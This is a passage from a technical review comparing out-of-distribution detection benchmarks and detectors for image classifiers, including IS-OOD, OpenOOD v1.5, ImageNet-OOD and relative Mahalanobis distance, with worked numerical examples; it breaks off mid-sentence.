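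Classifier rankings were very similar at neighbouring levels, with a rank correlation of 0.965 between levels 0 and 1. Galil and colleagues conclude that a few levels are usually enough to choose a model. That seems right for most of the range, since the correlation between levels 0 and 8 is still 0.787. But it drops to 0.376 between levels 0 and 10, so results on easy classes are weak evidence of which classifier is best on the hardest ones.

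The benefit of a better detector also varied by level. With ViT-L/32-384, replacing softmax with ODIN improved AUROC by 0.4% at level 0 and by 9% at level 10. For some other classifiers, ODIN became harmful as severity increased. These comparisons use different classes for softmax and ODIN because each detector has its own ranking. Galil and colleagues chose this design because a test set made from the classes that fool softmax would favour ODIN. ImageNet-O has a similar bias against the classifier used to select its images.

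### Can two models be compared on different classes?

Tailoring the test to the model makes the results harder to compare. If A has an AUROC of 0.60 at level 10 and B has 0.55, the two figures describe different classes. Galil and colleagues give an argument that A is nevertheless better in one respect:

1. A's AUROC on its own hardest group is higher than B's AUROC on B's hardest group.
2. A does at least as well on any other group as on its own hardest group.
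3. A's AUROC on B's hardest group is therefore higher than B's.

The argument applies only to B's hardest group. In the example, A must score at least 0.60 on that group, while B scores 0.55. But B might score 0.90 on the classes that A finds hardest, and a user who expects those classes would do better with B.

The second step also assumes that the group with the highest severity has the lowest AUROC. This needn't be true, because severity is an average of scores and AUROC depends on their order. Suppose every ID image scores 0.95. A class whose images all score 0.90 has a severity of 0.90 and an AUROC of 1. If half the images in another class score 0.99 and half score 0.50, that class has a severity of 0.745 and an AUROC of 0.5. The second class is much harder to detect, but the benchmark ranks it as easier. With a thousand classes in each group, such differences may mostly average out,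 and AUROC did fall with severity in practice, but the argument is still an approximation.

### An eight-by-eight grid

A severity level doesn't record why a class is hard. The images might show a similar animal, or the same animal photographed differently. Long and colleagues designed IS-OOD to measure these two kinds of shift separately, without relying on the classifier being tested.

They start with CLIP, which turns images and captions into vectors of the same length so that a picture and its description end up close together. They multiply the vector f by a square matrix W and cut the result in half:

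f_sem = first half of fW
f_cov = second half of fW

The first half is meant to contain what the image shows, and the second half its style. Large image collections rarely have style labels, so Long and colleagues trained W on text, where changing one thing at a time is easy. For example, the base text could be "a photo of an elephant", with "a sketch of an elephant" as the new style and "a photo of a gasket" as the new object. Training lowers two losses, where d is the cosine distance within one half of the vector and α is a fixed margin:

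L_sem = d_sem(base, new style) − d_sem(base, new object) + α
L_cov = d_cov(base, new object) − d_cov(base, new style) + α

The first loss moves the two elephants together in the semantic half and pushes the gasket away. The second loss moves the two photos together in the covariate half and pushes the two elephants apart. A third loss keeps W orthogonal, so it only rotates or reflects the vectors and discards no information.

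To check the split, they had CLIP classify ImageNet-1K test images by comparing them with the class names. Accuracy was 70.1% with the whole vector, 67.5% with the semantic half and 7.3% with the covariate half. The split works well but isn't complete, because the covariate half still scores above the 0.1% expected from guessing among a thousand classes.

The shift of a test image x is its distance from the nearest ID image z in each half:

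D_sem(x) = min over z of d_sem(x, z)
D_cov(x) = min over z of d_cov(x, z)

In practice, Long and colleagues used the tenth-nearest ID image, because a single nearest neighbour can be an accident. They measured about 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images in this way and divided each distance into eight levels, which makes 64 cells. The numbers of images in nine of them show how unevenly the images are spread:

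| | Semantic level 1 | Semantic level 4 | Semantic level 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate level 1 | 472,201 | 103,532 | 898 |
| Covariate level 4 | 8,397 | 291,404 | 217,905 |
| Covariate level 8 | 0 | 174 | 38,703 |

One cell is empty and five more have fewer than 100 images. Images with unfamiliar content also tend to have an unfamiliar style, at least as CLIP measures them. Long and colleagues could have avoided the sparse cells with a narrower range of distances, but they preferred to cover large shifts and leave some results out.

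### Forty points from nearest to farthest

The detectors all used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. Besides familiar ones, Long and colleagues tested DICE, which keeps only the most important weights in the last layer, ASH, which removes most of an image's feature activations, and RankFeat, which removes the largest component of the features. For each detector they averaged the AUROCs at every semantic level and fitted a line. Its slope, without the sign, is what they call sensitivity. With eight levels, an AUROC of xᵢ at level i and an average of x̄,

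sensitivity = | Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(i − 4.5) | / Σ (i − 4.5)²

They did the same for the covariate levels. The table gives the signed slopes in percentage points of AUROC per level. The last two columns are for Syn-IS, the set of generated images.

| Detector | IS-OOD, semantic | IS-OOD, covariate | Syn-IS, semantic | Syn-IS, covariate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | +5.59 | −1.95 | +2.33 | +0.23 |
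| ODIN | +5.26 | −0.46 | +2.71 | +0.72 |
| Mahalanobis distance | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.71 | +2.91 |
| KNN | +6.64 | −2.18 | +3.30 | +1.71 |
| DICE | +4.52 | −1.29 | +2.96 | −0.13 |
| ASH | +5.56 | −1.73 | +3.52 | +0.75 |
| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 | +2.85 | −0.72 |
| RankFeat | +0.79 | +0.83 | +0.91 | −1.03 |

Long and colleagues report that the AUROC of most detectors rises by almost 40 points from the smallest semantic shift to the largest, with GradNorm and RankFeat as the exceptions. The slopes are mostly consistent with this. Over seven steps, they imply a rise of about 39 points for maximum softmax probability and ASH and 46 for KNN, but only about 9 for GradNorm and 6 for RankFeat. Mahalanobis distance falls between these two groups, with a rise of about 25 points.

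On IS-OOD, a larger change in style (covariate shift) made new classes harder to detect for every detector except RankFeat. The averages probably understate both this effect and the improvement in detection as semantic shift grows, because some combinations of the two shifts have few images. The average for the highest covariate level comes almost entirely from images with a large semantic shift, which are easy to detect, so the drop looks smaller than it is. The average for the highest semantic level includes images in very unfamiliar styles, which lower it.

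A rise of 40 points is far larger than the 8-point rise on CIFAR-100 Splits. Contamination may explain part of the difference, because Long and colleagues did not remove familiar content by hand, and the closest levels contain subspecies of ID animals. Suppose 60% of the images at level 1 and 5% at level 8 show an ID class. By the contamination formula, a perfect detector's AUROC would be 0.70 at level 1 and 0.975 at level 8, a rise of 27.5 points with no change in how well it detects new classes. The true shares are unknown, so the size of this effect is also unknown.

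For the same reason, it is hard to agree with Long and colleagues that high sensitivity is a virtue. A detector with an AUROC of 1 at every level would have a semantic sensitivity of 0, the worst possible value. Their preference makes sense if the nearest images are effectively ID, because a good detector should then have an AUROC near 0.5 at level 1 and a higher one at later levels, but it makes less sense if those images show new classes that the user wants to detect.

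GradNorm's AUROC on ImageNet-21K as a whole is 0.701, slightly above the 0.680 of maximum softmax probability. If AUROC follows a straight line through these averages with the slopes in the table, GradNorm would rise from about 0.66 on level 1 to 0.75 on level 8, and maximum softmax probability from about 0.48 to 0.88. These rough estimates suggest that GradNorm, whose AUROC changes less with distance, is the better detector close to the training data. Depending on what the images show, it may catch more new classes there or just flag more images of training classes, such as African elephants.

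### Generated images in unusual styles

ImageNet-21K has few pictures in very unusual styles, so Long and colleagues generated Syn-IS to fill the gaps in the grid. They combined ImageNet-21K labels with 51 style templates, such as "stained glass" and "papercut collage", and sorted the prompts into the same kind of 64 cells. They then used a fast version of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to produce 5,000 images for each cell.

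As the change in style (the covariate shift) grew, seven of the eight detectors did worse on IS-OOD, but five of the eight did better on Syn-IS. Long and colleagues suggest that a moderate change in style only makes the content harder to recognise, so old and new classes are harder to tell apart, while a drastic change is so conspicuous that the detectors treat the style itself as OOD. This would be consistent with Tian and colleagues' results on corrupted images, where AUROC rose with the severity of the corruption, although those images showed familiar classes.

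Six of the eight semantic slopes became smaller, mainly because the detectors did better at low semantic levels. Long and colleagues attribute this to traces left by the image generator, which let a detector recognise an image as unusual even when its content is familiar. They don't report scores for generated pictures of ImageNet-1K classes in an ordinary photographic style, which would test the explanation directly.

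Another possible reason is that the two datasets measure distance differently. Syn-IS places each image by the distance between the CLIP vector of its prompt and those of the ImageNet-1K photographs, whereas IS-OOD compares photographs with photographs. A step from level 3 to level 4 may therefore differ in size between the two, so slopes per level aren't strictly comparable, and their signs are safer evidence than their sizes.

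GradNorm's overall performance fell sharply on the generated images, which Long and colleagues attribute to the number of objects in an image. GradNorm flags images with evenly spread softmax probabilities, and a generated picture of a single object tends to give less even probabilities than a busy photograph. However, its semantic slope more than doubled, to 2.85, steeper than that of maximum softmax probability. Long and colleagues' suggestion that GradNorm relies less on meaning than other detectors therefore holds for the photographs but not for the generated images. RankFeat's slope was nearly flat on both sets of images.

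### Is CLIP a fair referee?

Long and colleagues call CLIP a referee, assuming it was trained on enough images to measure distances accurately for both ImageNet-1K and the rest of ImageNet-21K. They object that the severity scores of Galil and colleagues come from a classifier trained only on ID data, which may misjudge new classes. That objection misses the purpose of severity, which is to find the inputs a given classifier misjudges, but it would be a good objection to using severity to measure how different two things are.

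The main evidence for CLIP's distances is that they predict the results of another network, a ResNet-50 that was not used to define the levels. For seven of the eight detectors, the correlation between semantic level and AUROC was at least 0.91, so CLIP must be measuring something that also affects the ResNet-50's results. A high correlation doesn't show that the levels are evenly spaced or that CLIP places individual images correctly.

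CLIP is probably least reliable close to the training data, where small differences matter most. When Galil and colleagues used it as a detector, the best version beat 96% of the other models on average but fell below the median at level 10. They suspect the cause is shared words. The captions "monarch butterfly" and "viceroy butterfly" are very similar, so any butterfly may seem close to a monarch. IS-OOD should reduce this problem by comparing images with each other, but the matrix that defines its semantic half was learned from captions.

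CLIP distance also doesn't depend on what the classifier was trained to distinguish. In the dog-breed experiment described earlier, an unseen breed would be at practically the same CLIP distance from the training data of both networks. Yet most detectors did much better with the network that had learned separate breeds than with the one that had learned a single "dog" label, where detectors were close to chance.

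The division into meaning and style has the same limitation. IS-OOD treats every ImageNet-21K label as meaning, including "beach" and "snow", and only styles, lighting and image alterations as covariate. In their later work on the Semantic Difference Space, Long and colleagues point out that a background is irrelevant to a model that detects objects but essential to one that recognises scenes, so no fixed division can be right for both. The grid is therefore best read as a map of how images differ according to CLIP, and different classifiers will fail in different parts of it.

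### Varying style on both sides

Another complaint is that IS-OOD leaves out shifted ID inputs. It varies the style of the OOD images but always compares them with ordinary ImageNet-1K test photographs. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, apparently with IS-OOD in mind. A detector that flagged every papercut as OOD would do well on the OOD papercuts in Syn-IS, and the benchmark would not penalise it for flagging a papercut of a dog from an ID class.

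Their alternative, ImageNet-X, splits the ImageNet-1K classes into 500 ID and 500 OOD classes. It divides the classes under each WordNet parent between the two sides, so a Dalmatian can be ID and a Great Pyrenees OOD. A second version, ImageNet-FS-X, adds corrupted images, artistic renderings and newly collected photographs, split by the same classes. Unusual styles therefore occur in both ID and OOD images, so flagging them does not help a detector tell the two apart.

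Noda and colleagues tested nine detectors that use CLIP, and the AUROC of every one fell when the styles varied, by between 3.7 and 7.3 percentage points. The best detector dropped from 0.810 to 0.751. The detectors ranked in much the same order on both versions (rank correlation 0.90). This fits the IS-OOD result that a change in style makes new classes harder to detect, and it doesn't rely on CLIP to define the distances. But ImageNet-X has only one semantic level, so it can't show at what semantic distance the detectors start to work.

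## How do detectors compare on near and unrelated data?

The broadest comparison of detectors on near and unrelated data is OpenOOD v1.5, whose final version Zhang and colleagues published in October 2024. It has only two levels of distance, near-OOD and far-OOD, but it tests about 40 methods on the same images.

### Six detectors on three training sets

For a network trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, the near-OOD sets are the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny-ImageNet, and the far-OOD sets are MNIST digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For one trained on ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD sets are iNaturalist plants, textures and OpenImage-O. The table gives the average AUROC in each group. The CIFAR figures come from three training runs of a ResNet-18, and the ImageNet figures from one ResNet-50.

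| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.798 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| KNN | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.806 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
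| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.802 | 0.829 | 0.770 | 0.864 |

On ImageNet-1K, all six detectors do worse on near-OOD data, by 0.09 to 0.19. Part of this gap comes from how Zhang and colleagues grouped the test sets. They found the thousand classes too varied to sort the sets by meaning, so they checked how well detectors did on each set and put the difficult ones in the near group. For CIFAR they grouped the sets by content, counting objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. The gap there is much smaller, between 0.02 and 0.06 on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 it reverses for maximum softmax probability and energy. CIFAR-100 has classes such as "forest" and "mountain", so scenes may not be very far from it.

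Contamination probably adds to the ImageNet gap too. In their audit, Bitterwolf and colleagues found a larger share of images with familiar classes in SSB-hard than in any of the three far-OOD sets. If NINCO is clean and the other four sets are as contaminated as they found, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 on all five would average about 0.82 on the near group and 0.86 on the far group. Contamination would then account for a gap of 0.04, less than half the smallest gap in the table.

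Newer detectors have mostly improved on unrelated data. On ImageNet-1K, going from maximum softmax probability to ASH closes 71% of the gap to a perfect AUROC on far-OOD data, but only 9% on near-OOD data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because near-OOD data is harder and partly because researchers designed and tested most earlier detectors on far-OOD data. Their best near-OOD AUROC was 0.822, for ASH on a network trained with AugMix, which alters training images. The comparison that Li and colleagues published with SynOOD in 2025 had the same highest near-OOD AUROC, on a near-OOD group that also included ImageNet-O.

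### Why a new class can look familiar

A near-OOD image shares many of the features that the classifier learned to respond to in the training images. Suppose a ten-class network gives a photograph of a truck a logit of 9 for "truck" and 0 for the other nine classes. The softmax probability of "truck" is e⁹/(e⁹ + 9), or 99.9%. The network wasn't trained on buses, but a bus also has wheels, windows and a box-shaped body, so it might get a logit of 6 for "truck". If the other logits are still 0, the probability of "truck" only falls to 97.8%, even though its logit is a third lower.

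The energy score reflects the difference, since −E(x) falls from about 9.0 to 6.0. This helps only if real trucks rarely score as low as 6. Some trucks will score that low because they are partly hidden or photographed from an odd angle. On near-OOD data, the energy score does about as well as maximum softmax probability in all three benchmarks above.

To find where in a network new classes begin to look different from old ones, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the strongest activation after each of its four stages. In the early stages, images of the other six classes produced much the same activations as familiar test images, and they differed only later. Images of house numbers already differed in the early stages, which respond to edges and textures. Some of the unrelated datasets looked more like the training data at later stages. A detector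 can therefore notice an unrelated image at several stages, whereas a new class from the same collection differs mainly in the last stages, where training has taught the network to sort every image into a known class.

### Subtracting what all images share

Mahalanobis distance has a different problem. It adds up deviations over all directions in feature space, including many that vary the same way within every class and so don't help identify an image's class. A near-OOD image may deviate clearly in one or two informative directions, but random variation in the others can hide this.

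Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) proposed a correction in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They fit one extra Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring the labels, and subtract the distance to it:

RMDₖ(z) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ) − (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)

Here z is the feature vector of an image, μₖ is the mean of class k, and Σ is the covariance matrix shared by the classes. The mean and covariance of the whole training set are μ₀ and Σ₀. The familiarity score is the negative of the smallest RMDₖ over all classes.

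Two features are enough for an example. Let the training set have two equally large classes with centres at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and let both features have a variance of 1 within each class. The classes differ only in feature 1. Over the whole training set, the mean is (0, 0), feature 1 has a variance of 1 + 3² = 10, and feature 2 still has a variance of 1. The distances below are squared:

| Image | Features | Distance to nearest class | Distance to whole training set | Relative distance |
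| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ID image, unusual in feature 2 | (3, 2.5) | 0 + 6.25 = 6.25 | 0.9 + 6.25 = 7.15 | −0.90 |
| New class | (1, 0.5) | 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 | 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 | 3.90 |

Ordinary Mahalanobis distance ranks the new class as more familiar than the ID image. Relative distance ranks them correctly because feature 2 contributes equally to the two distances being subtracted, so its contribution cancels.

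An ID image at 2.5 standard deviations is rare with only one shared feature, but real networks have hundreds of features. With 100 features like feature 2, the squared distance of ID images averages about 101, with a standard deviation of 14. A new class centred at 1 in feature 1 adds only 4 to that average. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance would then have an AUROC of about 0.58, while relative distance would have one of about 0.90, which doesn't depend on the number of shared features.

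The cancellation can also remove useful evidence. An image at (3, 10) deviates in feature 2 and has an ordinary distance of 100, but its relative distance is −0.90, the same as the ID image's. Relative distance could therefore, in principle, miss unrelated data that is unusual only in directions that don't separate the classes. These directions are roughly what Long and colleagues call the covariate space.

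This did not outweigh the benefit in OpenOOD v1.5, where relative distance did better than ordinary Mahalanobis distance on both near-OOD and far-OOD data. On near-OOD data, it scored more than 0.20 higher for both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. But that only made it about as good as maximum softmax probability, the 2016 baseline, with 0.802 against 0.803 on CIFAR-100 and 0.770 against 0.760 on ImageNet-1K.

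The network also affects which detector looks best. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 with two kinds of vision transformer, relative Mahalanobis distance did much better. ASH and ReAct, which caps unusually large activations, had been the two best detectors on ImageNet-1K with the ResNet, but both got much worse. The transformers had no clear overall advantage in detection, even though they classified about 81% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76% for the ResNet.

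### New classes without a change of style

Most far-OOD images differ from the training data in both subject and style. To separate the two, the dataset in *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) keeps the style as close as possible to that of ImageNet-1K and changes only the classes. All its images come from ImageNet-21K, which has the same collection procedure. The researchers narrowed down its classes in four steps:

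1. They removed every ImageNet-1K class, along with all its ancestors and descendants in WordNet.
2. They removed everything below "organism", because WordNet mixes biological and everyday categories. "Herbivore", for example, contains pictures of cattle but isn't an ancestor of "cattle".
3. They removed classes that a broader reading of the training labels would cover. A classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably a familiar animal in a new form.
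4. They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the ImageNet-1K classes. This excluded the viola, which looks like a violin unless the two are side by side. They then spent six hours removing mislabelled images.

This left 31,807 images in 637 classes, from fried eggs to capacitors. But steps 2 and 3 of the cleaning also removed many of the new classes closest in meaning to the old ones. The set has no unfamiliar spiders or butterflies, for example, so it is close to ImageNet-1K in style but not always in meaning.

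The researchers tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives average AUROCs for eight of the detectors. In the columns for ordinary ID images, the detector separates ImageNet-1K photographs from images of new classes. In the last two columns, the ID images are artistic renderings (ImageNet-R) or sketches of ImageNet-1K classes, and the OOD images are from ImageNet-OOD.

| Detector | Ordinary ID against OpenImage-O | Ordinary ID against ImageNet-OOD | Renderings against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
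| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| Largest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.404 | 0.410 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.389 | 0.399 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.359 | 0.318 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.462 | 0.418 |
| ReAct | 0.827 | 0.634 | 0.350 | 0.369 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.378 | 0.307 |
| KNN | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.369 | 0.263 |

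On OpenImage-O, which comes from a different photo collection, ASH beats maximum softmax probability by 0.055 and ViM beats it by 0.043. Both advantages disappear on ImageNet-OOD, where the largest gain by any of the nine detectors is 0.009, for a score based on cosine similarity. This suggests that the newer detectors' gains came mainly from detecting differences between collections, but the two test sets also contain different classes, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of style.

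The last two columns cover familiar classes in an unusual style. All eight detectors score below 0.5, which means they usually give a new class in an ordinary photograph a higher familiarity score than a known class in a drawing. KNN does this in about three quarters of the pairs that compare a sketch with a new object. Maximum softmax probability, the oldest of the eight, scores closest to chance.

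The renderings in ImageNet-R might simply be farther from the training data than the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. To check this, the researchers measured each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image, using a network trained without labels on a different photo collection. They sorted each dataset into 100 groups by this distance and measured AUROC for every group. Detection improved with distance, as Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan had found in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). But at the same distance, energy, ViM and ReAct flagged the renderings more readily than the new classes. This result depends on whether the network measures differences in style and meaning on a comparable scale, which is difficult to verify.

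A test on untrained networks is harder to interpret. A network with random weights has not learned any classes, so every AUROC should be about 0.5. This was true for ImageNet-OOD, but among corrupted images, detectors flagged blurry ones and accepted noisy ones, so their scores respond to simple image statistics even without training. This effect can't explain the results for drawings, because the detectors tended to accept ImageNet-R images when the network was untrained and to reject them when it was trained.

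Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a ResNet-50. On ImageNet-R, with the renderings counted as OOD, energy had an AUROC of 0.870 and maximum softmax probability had 0.805. On SSB-hard, both had 0.750. Wang and colleagues treat the ImageNet-R result as a success, because a car's vision system, for example, should detect that it has got dark. *ImageNet-OOD* finds the same behaviour but treats it as a weakness, because a detector meant to find new classes should accept familiar ones in any style.

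One way to settle the matter for a given user is failure detection, in which a detector should accept the images that the classifier labels correctly and flag all others, whatever the reason for the error. By this standard, the AUROC of maximum softmax probability on sketches against ImageNet-OOD rises from 0.464 to 0.768, because the classifier mislabeled many of the sketches that the detector had rejected. Maximum softmax probability was the best of the nine detectors in all five failure-detection tests.

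In failure detection on ordinary ImageNet-1K images and ImageNet-OOD, softmax scored 0.869 and the largest logit 0.841. The largest logit was slightly better at detecting new classes on the same images. The two detectors ranked the new classes almost identically, but the largest logit gave higher scores to familiar images that the classifier had mislabelled. Accepting those images is correct in new-class detection but a mistake in failure detection.

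### Does the winner on unrelated data also win on near data?

OpenOOD v1.5 has results for 19 post hoc detectors on all of its benchmarks, so we can check how well far-OOD results predict near-OOD ones. The table below adds ImageNet-200, which here means 200 ImageNet classes that also appear in ImageNet-R, not the set of the same name described earlier. The last column is the rank correlation between the detectors' near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs, calculated from the published averages.

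| Training set | Best on far-OOD data | Its near-OOD AUROC | Best near-OOD AUROC | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ViM | 0.887 | 0.906 (KNN) | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.802 | 0.811 (largest logit) | 0.59 |
| ImageNet-200 | ASH | 0.824 | 0.837 (softmax with temperature scaling) | 0.57 |
| ImageNet-1K | ASH | 0.782 | 0.782 (ASH) | 0.42 |

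ImageNet-1K is the only dataset where the same detector does best on both near-OOD and far-OOD data. On the others, the best far-OOD detector trails the best near-OOD detector by at most 0.02 AUROC on near-OOD data. Second or third place on far-OOD data is a less reliable sign of good near-OOD performance. On ImageNet-1K, ViM ranked third on the far-OOD sets, with an AUROC of 0.927, but fourteenth on the near-OOD sets, where its 0.721 was well below the 0.760 of maximum softmax probability.

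Zhang and colleagues write that near-OOD results on ImageNet-1K improve roughly in proportion to far-OOD results. This describes all 19 detectors better than it describes the top 15. The other four, including ordinary Mahalanobis distance, rank last on both near-OOD and far-OOD data. Among the top 15, the rank correlation between near-OOD and far-OOD results is −0.17, so far-OOD results can identify the detectors that don't work but don't help in choosing among the rest. All the ImageNet-1K figures come from a single network, and the order could change with another one.

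The ranking of detectors also depends on which near-OOD data researchers use. GradNorm beats maximum softmax probability on ImageNet-1K's far-OOD sets (0.903 to 0.852) and loses on the near-OOD sets (0.730 to 0.760), whereas the fitted IS-OOD curves suggest the reverse. ReAct ranked second on near-OOD data with OpenOOD's ResNet-50, but only eighth of nine on ImageNet-OOD, averaged over 13 networks. Wang and colleagues found that the best cut-off for ReAct varied between OOD datasets, which may partly explain the difference. But Mukhoti and colleagues found the same ranking on generated and conventional ImageNet sets, though they compared only a few detectors.

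### Open-set recognition

Open-set recognition is a separate field that also studies new classes. Its researchers usually train on some classes of a dataset and test on the others, so most of their tests are near-OOD. Wang and colleagues ran methods from both fields on both kinds of test and found a strong correlation between results on the two.

Their experiments mainly used CIFAR-10, where OpenOOD's near-OOD and far-OOD rankings also agree best. They compared 11 scores on ordinarily trained ResNet-18 networks, using six unrelated datasets and four open-set tests. The scores' average results on the two groups have a rank correlation of 0.83. The main exception is G-ODIN, a trainable version of ODIN, which ranked first on the unrelated datasets with an average AUROC of 0.972 but sixth on the open-set tests with 0.862. Energy ranked first on the open-set tests with 0.903.

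A larger exception appeared after training with Outlier Exposure. GradNorm then had the highest average on unrelated data (0.994) but the lowest AUROC on held-out Tiny-ImageNet classes (0.606). Maximum softmax probability scored less than 0.01 lower on unrelated data (0.986) and 0.18 higher on the held-out classes (0.787).

### Sixteen pairs of datasets

An earlier study, *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It compared maximum softmax probability, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and the paper's own detector on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, using the same ResNet-34 architecture and training schedule throughout. None of the four detectors beat another on all 16 pairs.

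Two small datasets were constructed to show that this is not just noise. Each consists of points in a plane, with two familiar classes and one new class. The datasets were used to compare a linear classifier's confidence with the distance to the nearest training point.

- In one dataset, the familiar classes are clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the new class is around (6.5, 6.5). The classifier draws its boundary between the two clusters, and its confidence grows with distance from that boundary. The new class is farther away than either cluster, so confidence has an AUROC of 0. Distance has an AUROC of 1.
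- In the other, the new class is around (0, 0), close to the boundary, so the classifier is unsure about it and confidence has an AUROC of 1. But one familiar class has a few stray training points near (−0.8, −0.8), which make the new class look familiar. Distance has an AUROC of only 0.325.

The new class resembles far-OOD data in the first dataset and near-OOD data in the second. The "inconsistent" results on real images partly fit this division. Mahalanobis distance beat maximum softmax probability on 14 of the 16 pairs. It lost when CIFAR-100 was the training set and the OOD data was CIFAR-10 (0.753 to 0.781) or STL-10 (0.776 to 0.794), which both consist of photographs of animals and vehicles. An exception to the pattern is that Mahalanobis distance won by 0.897 to 0.867 with CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as near-OOD data.

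In OpenOOD v1.5, Mahalanobis distance scored lower than maximum softmax probability on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10 too, with 0.842 against 0.880. The training data and network family were the same, but the depth and training procedure differed. OpenOOD also added Tiny-ImageNet to the near group. The score of Mahalanobis distance had a standard deviation of 0.024 across OpenOOD's three training runs, so at least part of the disagreement may be due to the particular networks.

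Six of the 16 pairs are also poor tests because they use the resized versions of Tiny-ImageNet and LSUN, which Zhang and colleagues later excluded because of visible artefacts. Mahalanobis distance beat maximum softmax probability on all six, which makes its overall record look better than it should.

Tajwar and colleagues also tuned ODIN and Mahalanobis distance using images from the OOD test set itself. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, this raised ODIN's AUROC on house numbers from 0.812 to 0.962 but left it at 0.785 on CIFAR-10. Mahalanobis distance improved from 0.881 to 0.943 on house numbers and stayed at 0.753 on CIFAR-10. Even the best possible settings made no difference on this near-OOD pair, which suggests that the problem there is the information the scores use rather than their tuning.

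The amount of training data changed the rankings more than tuning did. With a tenth of the training images and no tuning on OOD data, Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 3 of the 16 pairs, down from 12. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the drop to the covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate. A result from a large benchmark may therefore not apply to someone with a few hundred images of a rare disease.

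### When training on outliers helps

OpenOOD v1.5 appears to contradict the finding from several earlier studies that Outlier Exposure does little for near-OOD data. On CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure raised the near-OOD AUROC to 0.883, compared with 0.811 for the best post hoc detector. Its far-OOD AUROC was 0.814, lower than that of several detectors that needed no outliers.

The choice of outliers explains the difference. Zhang and colleagues trained with 597 ImageNet classes as outliers, and one of their two near-OOD sets, Tiny-ImageNet, consists of similar pictures from other ImageNet classes. In CIFAR-40, by contrast, the outlier set excluded the classes most similar to the test classes. Outlier Exposure seems to help with inputs that resemble the outliers, whether they are near- or far-OOD.

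Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the network's activations. For CIFAR-10, the 300,000 outlier images used in training produced activations similar to those of the test outliers. For ImageNet, the activations were less similar, both for pictures of places and for YFCC15M, a much broader collection of photographs. Training on YFCC15M lowered the AUROC on SSB-hard from 0.751 to 0.726 and on hard bird species from 0.793 to 0.703. More varied outliers were therefore no substitute for outliers that resemble the new classes, and developers rarely know in advance what those classes will look like.

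### Combining three classifiers

If different detectors are good at different distances, combining them may work better than choosing one. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, average the class probabilities of three classifiers:

- an ordinary network trained on the ID images
- CLIP used without further training, which compares an image with the class names
- a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features

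The familiarity score is either the largest averaged probability or the entropy of the average. Suppose three classifiers each give one of three classes a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each. If they all give 0.9 to the same class, the largest average is 0.9. If each gives 0.9 to a different class, every average is (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.33, and the detector can flag the image even though each classifier was confident.

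Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report that both CLIP classifiers are generally stronger on far-OOD data, while an ordinary network can be a strong near-OOD detector. The contrast is clearest for images unlike those CLIP usually handles well. On photographs of textures, an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on some texture classes detected the held-out, near-OOD classes much better than CLIP did without additional training.

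They report that the combination achieves state-of-the-art results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using OpenOOD's near-OOD and far-OOD sets, and is more robust to mislabelled training images and changes in style. Averaging requires running CLIP alongside the ordinary network, but only one model needs full training.

The method depends on the classifiers making different mistakes. If all three call a viceroy butterfly a monarch, the averaged probability stays high and the detector accepts the image. The classifiers that Galil and colleagues studied usually did mistake viceroys for monarchs.

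## What does the gap mean for models pretrained on web data?

CLIP learned from images and captions collected on the web, which very probably include viceroy butterflies. A viceroy is still OOD for a classifier that uses CLIP to sort images into the ImageNet-1K classes, because it belongs to none of them. For a network trained only on its ID classes, "outside the training data" and "outside the task's classes" mean nearly the same thing, but with pretraining on other data, an input can be outside the task's classes without being outside the training data.

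### Outside which data?

Suppose a developer takes a network pretrained on web images and fine-tunes it, which means training it further, on colour photographs of fifty garden birds. An input can then be inside or outside three different things:

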